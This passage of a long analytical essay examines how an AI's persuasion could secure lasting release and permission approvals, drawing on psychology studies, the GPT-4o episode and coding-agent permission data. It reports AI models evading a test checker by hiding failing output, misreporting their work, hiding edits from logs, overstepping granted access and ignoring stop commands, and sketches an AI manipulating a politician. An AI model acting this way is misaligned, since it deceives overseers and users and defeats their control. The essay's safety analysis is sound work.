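However, the original result has not replicated well. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition that should produce escalation and found none. After the bad news, some kinds of participant cut the division's money and others split the funds about evenly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts, one that failed and one with mixed results. Researchers have also proposed many causes of escalation besides responsibility for the first decision. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning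 Up the Big Muddy*, compared these causes in a meta-analysis because hardly anyone had done so systematically in more than 35 years of research.

People tend to stay with a project they have already spent money on. But when they are deciding whether to keep using something they have paid for, the past spending influences them less as time passes. A deployed model is more like a finished purchase than an unfinished project, so this reason for keeping it may fade along with the persuasion.

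### Leaving things as they are

People may also keep an approval because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between investments such as company shares and government bonds. In another version, much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and moving it cost very little. Students chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement.

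Pooling all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that if a share N of people choose an option from a neutral list, the share who choose it when it is already in place is roughly

0.17 + 0.83 × N

When two options are equally popular, the existing one therefore wins by about 59% to 41%. Unpopular options gain the most from being the existing one. If boards followed the same rule, about 42% would keep an already running system that only 30% would approve as a new one, and about 25% would keep one that only 10% would approve.

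An approval is a status quo that the deciders chose themselves, and the evidence that people stick with their own earlier choices is weaker. Students leased aircraft for a regional airline over two years, and could change the fleet between years at no cost. In the version with the clearest result, 62% leased a large fleet when the first year's forecast was bad. Among students who had a good forecast first, and so mostly leased a large fleet, 79% chose a large fleet when the second year's forecast was bad. But two of the task's four versions produced no significant effect, and in one of those two the differences were in the opposite direction. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the ordinary questions with about 300 Americans in each of two experiments. They confirmed the bias for budgets, investments and jobs, but not for the colour of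 a car.

Outside the laboratory the inertia looks stronger. Only about 3% of Harvard's employees changed their health plan each year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the old Blue Cross plan was about two to four times as common among long-standing members as among new members of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep. Xiao and colleagues describe a similar comparison between two American states with different default car insurance. In Pennsylvania, where drivers could save money by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20% bought it.

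These results allow a rough guess at s. On the bell curve used earlier, with an invented standard deviation of 15 points, moving from 50% to 59% takes about 3 points. If s is 3 and J is zero, the decider who started 10 points short withdraws after 9 to 19 days, so inertia of this size only delays the withdrawal. The differences at Harvard correspond to 9 to 14 points, which could prevent it altogether. Part of that is not bias, since changing health plans could mean leaving a familiar doctor, but s is meant to include both good and bad reasons for staying put.

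Some Harvard employees did switch health plans when the new option was familiar. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, about 5% of all members switched to it from the old one in its first year. A developer may similarly find it much easier to replace a model with a similar one than to leave users with nothing they recognise.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and stopped letting ChatGPT users choose older models, including GPT-4o. According to *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, customer support had told the writer in June that no existing model would disappear. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and felt human.

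OpenAI reversed course almost at once. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that the reversal came amid cancelled subscriptions. Altman announced further changes on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by then GPT-4o was a standard option for all paying users, and that Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

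On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Since then it had released newer models whose warmth users could adjust, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people. Users protested again, and sent thousands of messages to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Developers could still use the model in their own programs, and some users used this access to build replacements for themselves.

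The GPT-4o episode shows how a company can come under pressure to keep a model after its own enthusiasm has gone. OpenAI's leaders already preferred GPT-5, but users still wanted GPT-4o. Many of them talked with it every day, so whatever attached them to it had no time to fade. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to bring this about. The case doesn't show that protests would make OpenAI keep a model it considered dangerous, because it didn't withdraw GPT-4o for that reason. In April 2025, it had quickly rolled back an update that made the same model flatter users.

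It also took OpenAI about six months to make the removal permanent. In that time it improved the alternatives, and most people gradually stopped using the old model. This is a sensible way to retire a product, but it is far too slow if the product is dangerous.

### The burden of proof changes sides

The people who want to release a model have to show that it is safe enough. Once customers depend on it, the burden of proof shifts to the people who want to withdraw it, who have to show that the danger justifies the disruption.

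The numbers from the example about publishing weights, benefits worth 10 a year from a harmless model and harm worth 25 from a dangerous one, can show how far the burden moves. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and suppose only one more year matters. Running the model for that year is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 25 × p = 10 − 35p

A company that has not yet released the model should do so if this is positive, which means if p is below about 29%. If the model is already in use and withdrawing it costs c, the company should withdraw it only if 10 − 35p is less than −c, or

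p > (10 + c) / 35

If c is 5, p must exceed 43%, and if c is 15, it must exceed 71%. A test that leaves the probability of danger at 35% is therefore enough to prevent a release but not to end one already under way. This difference arises even though nobody in the example is biased or has changed their mind.

Withdrawing a model also tends to become harder as customers come to rely on it. Support for an approval may fall in the months after a persuasive conversation, but the doubt needed to reverse the approval rises over the same months. If that threshold rises quickly enough, the best chance to withdraw the model comes early, while most of the persuasion's effect remains.

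Customers can quickly come to depend on a model. Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, writes that people built work processes on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, so when the US government had it switched off, businesses needed a replacement that same week. Shah argues that such disruptions hurt customers more than developers, and that developers should build systems that can be turned off without stranding anyone.

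If customers bore the whole loss when a model was withdrawn, a developer that cared only about its own interests would withdraw models too readily. GPT-4o's users could make its developer share some of that loss by cancelling their subscriptions and complaining in public. A developer is most likely to keep a doubtful model when losing customers would hurt it and the people at risk have no similar leverage.

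### What makes withdrawal easier

Regret is a common explanation for status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues explain that people often regret a bad result more when they caused it by acting than when they let it happen. A director who expects to feel this way will leave a model running. After an earlier failure, though, the pattern can reverse. In 2002 the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. Most thought that a coach who changed nothing and lost again would feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost again, while 31% thought the opposite.

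Fear of blame probably works in a similar way. While a model is popular and nothing has gone wrong, the person who withdraws it has to answer for the lost income, but after a public accident, the person who left it running has more to explain. Regret and fear of blame should therefore do the most to encourage withdrawal after a visible failure, and the least when decision-makers have merely become less convinced, as happens when persuasion fades.

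New deciders have no past choice of their own to defend. The lasting change in the holiday experiment appeared only in people who had chosen for themselves, and in Staw's experiment the students who had inherited a failing investment put less money into it. There is also some evidence from working organisations. In *Banking on Commitment*, a study of commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea of separating the first decision from later responsibility in another organisation and found conditional support for it.

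The banks' policy also led some lenders to avoid downgrading risky borrowers, because a downgrade would bring in the monitors, and to commit more to those borrowers. If an AI company assigned a fresh reviewer to every model that had a serious incident, its staff might record fewer incidents as serious.

At Anthropic, the same two people approve deployments and the later reports on them. If people who had no part in the deployment decision approved the reports instead, they would have no earlier choice of their own to justify. They would still have to consider the customers already using the model.

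Outside pressure has worked fastest so far, as with the April 2025 update and Fable 5. But outside pressure from users also brought GPT-4o back in August. People who miss a model notice the day it disappears, while those it might harm often can't know they have anything to complain about.

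## How do small grants of access differ from the release of a model?

A developer may spend weeks deciding whether to release a model. People who use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and operating other software, decide within seconds whether to let it delete a folder, install a program or send an email. Programmers may answer dozens or hundreds of the agent's permission requests in a day, usually alone, and they seldom review their answers.

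Small grants of access resemble the one-time decision in the argument from a single yes more closely than a release does. The person granting access doesn't need a colleague to agree. The agent makes its request while the person is working with it, so any influence it has is still at full strength (in the threshold model, r(t) is practically 1). The agent then acts at once, so a change of mind a minute later may come too late. Most requests, though, are for actions that are easy to correct.

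### How people answer permission requests

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate is consistent with careful review, because someone who judged every request perfectly would also approve 97% if 3% were bad, and Anthropic thinks most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they are clearly able to say no, though some may just prefer another approach.

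Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Only the text of the request had changed, so nobody had argued for the command.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result in support of a feature that replaces human approval. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own projects to catch even half of such commands.

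*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people were much more careful in a different setting. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the actions the tasks required. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. These people may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the requests were few and in plain language.

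Another group in the same experiment set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond their tasks. They saw fewer requests than the people who decided on every request (about 11 instead of 18), but refused a smaller share of the bad ones. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the difference needs confirming.

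Programmers give mixed reports of how carefully they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about these requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, which can do the most damage.

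Looking harder doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people found few of the defects as on tasks where people found most of them.

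### Getting used to warnings

People respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. Reading a familiar message faster is sensible unless its content has changed.

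Habituation affects what people do as well as how long they look at warnings. In a three-week experiment, students installed apps on their own phones after learning which four permissions they must never grant. At the start they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for one of these permissions, and by the end they rejected 64%. People got used to warnings more slowly when the warnings kept changing their appearance, and their caution partly recovered after a day's rest.

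A director's support for a release tends to weaken over time, but each request an agent makes leaves its user more likely to approve the next. Directors vote on releases too rarely for repetition to affect them much.

### A moment's assent

Trials of phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to get someone to click a link or give up a password, provide the closest experimental evidence that momentary persuasion can be enough. The sender needs only one click, so it doesn't matter what the recipient thinks of the sender the next day.

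Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, to receive one of four kinds of message. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a trial with 7,741 recipients at a university as part of its security training. The table shows the share of people who clicked.

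| Message | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| General, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by AI with human help | Not separately comparable: 56% | Not tested |

The smaller trial had only about 25 people in each group, so its 54% could easily be off by 20 points. Its participants had also signed up expecting marketing emails. In the larger trial, people had received training material and a warning a week before the messages began. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the institutes behind that trial, suggests that click rates would be higher without the training and with better models than the simple ones the researchers used. A human expert writing tailored messages did more than twice as well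 as the AI in that trial, so the AI's advantage was its price, about three cents a message.

At that price, an attacker can tolerate a low success rate. If each recipient has an independent 10% chance of clicking, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will click. Czybik and colleagues note that a single compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation. People who resist once may also give in later. During monthly phishing exercises at a large American hospital system, about 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once after eight months.

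These percentages don't estimate how often people would grant an agent a dangerous permission. Clicking a link is a smaller step than handing over access, and neither trial measured what people would have done after clicking. Phishing also relies on deception by a stranger, while an agent is a tool the person has chosen and already trusts with the task. That trust might make the person more likely to approve a dangerous request, or the person might know the task well enough to notice that the request isn't part of it.

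### One large grant and many small ones

Approving a single request can grant a lot of access. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked it. A person who expected a request about billing might have approved it without noticing the difference.

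Small grants of access can add up to the equivalent of a release. Permission to read customer records is harmless on its own, and so is permission to send email, but an agent with both can leak the records. With n permissions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 permissions make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. Most pairs are harmless, but permission requests generally cover one action at a time, so people usually don't consider the combinations.

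Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and nothing narrows it again. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some of the permission rules people write are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent run almost anything.

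These standing grants matter more than their number suggests. Suppose a harmful plan needs five dangerous steps, and the person catches each one with the 13.6% probability from Anthropic's test, independently of the others. The chance that all five get through is

0.864^5 ≈ 48%

Even a very inattentive person stops the plan about half the time. If the first approval also removes the need for later ones, the person has only one chance to stop the plan, and its chance of success rises to 86%. A harmful agent would therefore gain most by asking for permission to act without further approval.

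### What limits the damage

Narrow access protects people even when they have stopped paying attention. If an agent can write only to one project folder, it can't damage anything outside that folder, even if someone approves its actions carelessly. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81% said they were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, and 98% were more comfortable granting permission only to read. That preference is reasonable as long as the bounds are actually enforced.

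An expiry date stops old permissions from piling up. Someone who grants one standing permission a week will have 52 after a year, which form 1,326 pairs. If each expires after 30 days, only about four will be in force at a time, forming six pairs. But a small, renewable approval like this does little good if the software simply prompts the user to renew it and the user clicks yes out of habit. Letting permissions lapse silently until the agent next needs them would be safer, much as Android phones withdraw permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months. How well expiry works for AI agents has yet to be tested.

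Logs let people discover a bad decision they made when nobody else was watching. About two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues check an agent's logs or reasoning, and 52% check the result once the agent has finished. The agent must not be able to tamper with the log, because an early version of Claude Mythos Preview hid an unauthorised edit from a change history. Logs can't bring back what the agent has deleted, though they may show what to restore from a backup.

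Stopping an agent mid-task can prevent further damage, and 69% of the practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so they may be watching the work more closely than their fewer approvals suggest. But telling an agent to stop isn't always enough, so the software around it has to be able to cut it off. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

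### Leaving approval to another model

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have by default replaced most permission requests with an automatic check. A separate AI model reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. When given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of them.

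Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the checker into a bad decision. Withholding explanations from human approvers is harder, because they often need them to understand a technical command.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. A checker can therefore treat consent as covering things the person never considered, even if nobody has persuaded them of anything. Anthropic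 warns that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. An error in the check could also recur for every user, whereas different human approvers make different mistakes.

### When nobody needs persuading

How long persuasion lasts may seem irrelevant to small grants of access, because people approve almost every request and the software often doesn't require approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 tools that can destroy data with 25 open-source applications through which agents could use them. Under the default settings, 60.7% of the pairs required no human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications lowered this to 47.5%. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off.

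The objection is correct for routine requests. In the threshold model, the user is already past the threshold for approval before the agent argues for access, so there is no persuasive effect to fade. An agent with no persuasive ability would therefore get the same approval. Warning users about manipulation would do little to reduce the risk from these approvals, while narrower access would reduce it whatever their reason for approving.

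Persuasion could still matter for requests that make people hesitate, such as those to delete files or gain administrative control, and it could matter more for decisions about settings. The healthcare company Garner Health made automatic approval the default for all 550 employees. A manager elsewhere might give an agent wide access after an impressive demonstration. That manager would have time to consult a colleague first, and could narrow the access a month later if their enthusiasm had worn off and no harm had yet occurred. Waiting a week before changing a setting that governs a hundred daily requests would cause little disruption, although nobody could wait that long before answering each request.

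## What changes when many people decide and the AI shapes their evidence?

The threshold model has one persuader and one decider. Permission requests often fit this description, but more people usually have a say in releasing a frontier model, even when a chief executive makes the final decision. Extra deciders make a temporary influence less dangerous only if the persuader has to win them over separately.

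Suppose five people must all agree to a release, and an AI has a 50% chance of winning over each of them. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five approve is

0.5^5 = 1/32 ≈ 3%

Now suppose that none of the five has time to examine the model, so they all rely on the same misleading brief. If the brief convinces one of them, it convinces them all. The chance of approval is then 50%, the same as if one person decided alone.

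Most groups are somewhere in between. Let c be the share of cases in which the five move together, while in the rest they decide independently. (In this simple model, c is also the correlation between any two people's votes.) The chance of approval is

0.5 × c + (1 − c) / 32

With c at 0.2, this is 12.5%, the same as for three independent people. So a modest overlap in what people have read has the same effect as removing two members from the panel. With c at 0.5, it is about 27%, slightly worse than for two independent people.

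The voting rule matters too. The table shows the chance of approval for three strengths of persuader.

| Rule | 30% chance with each person | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |
| Three of the five must agree | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Any one of them can approve | 83% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Any of these rules, if everyone follows one brief | 30% | 50% | 70% |

A majority vote protects against a weak persuader but helps a strong one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in juries in 1785, where majority voting makes the verdict more reliable if jurors are usually right and less reliable if they are usually wrong. If everyone follows the same brief, the voting rule makes no difference.

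One person with different evidence can help more than several extra readers of the brief. Suppose the fifth member ignores the brief and runs a test that catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If all five must agree, the chance of approving a dangerous model falls from 50% to 10%. Under majority rule, the chance stays at 50% because the other four can outvote the tester.

Requiring unanimity also blocks some good releases. If each of five independent people would approve a safe model 90% of the time, the panel approves it only 59% of the time. All these percentages are invented. Real directors also talk to one another, so one who finds a flaw in the brief can warn the rest.

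### Advice instead of a pitch

A shared brief is more worrying if the AI helps write it. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would probably be more like an excellent adviser than the salesman that people who worry about persuasive AI tend to imagine. The AI would have been right so often that it would be in people's interest to believe it, and they might never notice the one false piece of advice.

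In one example, an AI wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser. Six apparently separate sources support the accusation, but all of them trace back to the AI. The AI makes the accusation itself, the chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published unflattering graphs, and constituents are sending angry emails. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. The politician has also learned to listen to the AI's warnings, because ignoring one about an infrastructure bill cost the state $40 million in repairs.

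Most of the persuasive effect can come from counting those sources separately. Suppose the politician initially sees a 10% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each item is twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Six independent items would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 88%. If all six come from one source, they should count as a single item, which raises the probability only to about 18%.

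The AI doesn't have to lie either. Suppose a dangerous model passes each safety test half the time. It would pass ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. But if the company runs 20 tests, the model will pass at least ten more often than not, and the AI can then write a brief that lists ten passes and omits the failures without making a false statement.

The story about the politician is fiction and rests on strong assumptions. Its AIs are better than people at every remote job, try hard to spread particular falsehoods, and cooperate with one another. The author doesn't think they could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. There is better evidence about how much access such systems might have. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network. That gives AI systems an opportunity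 to influence officials, but it is little evidence about whether they would succeed.

The book experiment described earlier provides some evidence that people miss this kind of influence, though someone choosing an e-book has little reason to look for it.

While monitoring Claude Opus 4.8, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic also found a small real case of an AI hiding unfavourable evidence. An automatic checker would not let the model stop working until its tests passed. The checker used another AI model, which saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the session's record. Opus 4.8 decided that the failing tests were unrepresentative and read the checker's code. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. This event was very rare, the stakes were low, and the judge was a machine, but it shows that a current model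 can try to win approval by controlling what the judge sees, without making any argument.

### Why a document doesn't fade

Persuasion fades partly because people forget what changed their minds. But people can reread a report before each review, which may restore its influence. If so, r(t) in the threshold model returns towards 1 at every review. An AI that relied on conversation would have to talk with the decider each time to have the same effect, whereas a document could have it even after the company had switched the AI off.

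This complicates the advice to reread the safety report on the day of the vote. Rereading helps if the report is sound, because it reminds directors of the danger, but a misleading report persuades them again. Banning directors from contact with the model also helps little if the board papers include a summary it wrote. Nobody has measured how much of a report's original effect on deciders returns when they reread it.

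Putting things in writing also makes mistakes easier to find. In October, METR could challenge Anthropic's claims about July because Anthropic had written them down. A conversation between an AI and a chief executive may leave nothing for an outsider to examine. A false claim in a report can last much longer than a mood created by persuasion, but one correction can remove it for every later reader.

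Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, treats this channel as a serious threat, considering how a model might use its access within an organisation to interfere with decisions, for example by altering safety research results. Anthropic thinks such harm is very unlikely when people closely review a model's work, and more likely when the model does long technical tasks with little oversight. It judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. When it made Fable 5 generally available in June, Anthropic also assessed the risk of a model undermining decisions within major governments. These assessments describe possible harms rather than recorded incidents.

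More ordinary inaccuracies have already occurred. Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy without checking it properly, and said it had tested work from end to end when it had not. In another case, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A manager who relied on those reports would have been misled about the work, whether or not the model had any larger aim.

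### A model reviews a safety assessment

Anthropic has also asked one of its models to check a document that outsiders use to judge the release of another. In May 2026, it gave Mythos Preview a nearly final draft of the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the part of the system card about whether Opus 4.8 might act against people's intentions.

It could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and direct other AI agents to help. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important failings. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that could be published, leaving out trade secrets, details that would help people misuse the model, and claims that staff could not yet support.

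Mythos Preview's review found the draft broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith. It suggested three improvements. The first concerned the draft's conclusion that Opus 4.8's increasing speculation during training about how its work would be graded had not affected its outward behaviour. The review suggested acknowledging more clearly that no test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in training because that earns a good score. The second was to connect more clearly two findings about the model stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. The third was for staff to confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training applied to the version they were releasing.

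Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. Its published response doesn't address the other two points.

Nothing here suggests manipulation. Mythos Preview was checking whether the draft matched the staff's own discussions, not deciding whether Anthropic should release Opus 4.8, and its suggestions would have made the document more cautious. But Anthropic did include the AI's judgment, as an additional source of assurance, in a published document that people use to judge a release.

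The setup also let an earlier review shape a later one. In April, Mythos Preview had reviewed the assessment of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review's remark that staff had put that assessment together "under real time pressure". According to All Things How, the review also noted that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases, and Anthropic broadly agreed. When Anthropic asked for a review of the Opus 4.8 assessment without further instructions, Mythos Preview found its earlier review on Slack and wrote something very similar. Staff then told it to avoid discussions of previous reviews. Without that instruction, the second review would have looked separate but added little to the first.

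Such a review adds more assurance when the model approves fewer unfair drafts. Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that a draft is fair, and the model approves 95% of fair drafts. Its approval raises their confidence to only 71% if it also approves 90% of unfair drafts, but to 92% if it approves 20% of them. A company could estimate how often the model approves unfair drafts by planting serious omissions in some drafts and counting how many the model misses.

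When asked whether it endorsed its training, Mythos Preview raised a similar problem. It said that it was judging Anthropic's written values using values it had got from them, and that its endorsement was worthless if any model trained this way would give it. Anthropic had also asked the model to describe itself based on Slack discussions, and found that it tended to tell overly neat stories that missed nuance. Staff should therefore give more weight to its specific objections than to its overall verdict. They don't need to trust the model to check, for example, whether a test for training-gaming exists.

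System cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July also include a review by Claude, so these reviews have become routine. It is now more important to find out how many omissions they miss.

### How well people push back

Organisations also learn. People who see a colleague fall for a trick become harder to trick, whereas a software flaw works on every copy of a program until somebody repairs it. On this view, an AI that began to gain power through persuasion would face rivals, journalists and regulators who wanted to stop it, and it could not keep using the same trick for long.

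One answer is that people such as Lenin and Napoleon took control of countries despite plenty of resistance. An AI could support many ambitious people at once, concentrate on those who made progress, and wait for a crisis. These examples show that resistance sometimes fails, but not how often, since people remember successful revolutionaries better than failed ones. Lenin and Napoleon also had parties or armies behind them, and it is conjecture that an AI could reproduce their success by choosing good candidates.

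There is evidence that companies adapt. OpenAI promised to block launches over sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic planned more realistic tests after the surprises with Mythos Preview. But both changes came after the original decisions. Learning from a mistake can only improve later approvals, and a dangerous one-time decision may leave no opportunity for them.

People may also avoid an AI that they know to be extremely persuasive. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, discusses a proposal to have an AI persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development. It imagines one world leader going into a room with the AI and coming out with completely different views, and its writers say they wouldn't volunteer to go next. The page also argues that an AI able to persuade people despite such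 wariness would have to understand them so well, and be so generally capable, that nobody should consider it safe just because it only talks.

Both parts of that argument are conjecture, though it seems reasonable that people would avoid such an AI. Their caution would offer little protection against the adviser in the politician's story, because nobody changes dramatically after talking to it. The politician makes one bad decision among many good ones, so colleagues have no obvious reason to stop using the AI.

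Rival AI systems might expose a misleading one. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would help copies of one AI coordinate. But its author doubts that rivals would always be willing and able to expose each other. People who watched two AIs disagree might distrust both, pick a favourite, or dismiss the dispute as a routine error. The author also expects people who distrust their AIs to work more slowly and lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for daily work but less relevant to a single release vote, where a company can take an extra day to check the brief.

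Outsiders have had more measurable success, mostly when they had evidence of their own. Amazon's researchers tried Fable 5 themselves, and ChatGPT's users experienced GPT-4o's flattery firsthand. Outsiders who rely on a company's documents have less evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the main results depend on internal testing systems, private methods or configurations that the public cannot use. It found similar practices across the industry, and more information on model comparisons in Anthropic's card than in those it reviewed from OpenAI and Google. When nobody outside a company can repeat a result, all outside readers depend on the same company account, however many of them there are.

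### Looking at the original evidence

Good tests have an advantage over all these defences because a model's arguments cannot change the record of what it did. A model that steals its own weights during a test has failed, however good its explanation. But a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the sessions in its main behavioural tests.

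There are also far too many results for people to read unaided. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to help summarise several hundred thousand records from Mythos Preview's training, and researchers then read summaries and related records. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 in the same way for Opus 4.8. The results of the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview likewise reached research leaders as a single recommendation. Condensing results is a sensible way to prepare a quick decision, but it gives everyone the same brief.

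Deciders can protect themselves against some omissions by reading a random sample of the original records. If a model misbehaves in 5% of sessions, reading 60 sessions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95), and would take one person perhaps a few days. If it misbehaves in one session in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 sessions for the same chance. The most worrying behaviour can be that rare. Anthropic estimates that early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it in fewer than one interaction in 100,000.

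People can check for common problems themselves but need AI to search for rare ones. They can open any record the AI flags and see whether it was right, but they have no reason to open the ones it leaves out. Adding known bad records to those being searched would show how many the AI misses, provided it can't tell which ones were added. The results should go directly to someone who can veto the release, because a tester whose findings reach the board only through the shared brief gives it no independent protection.
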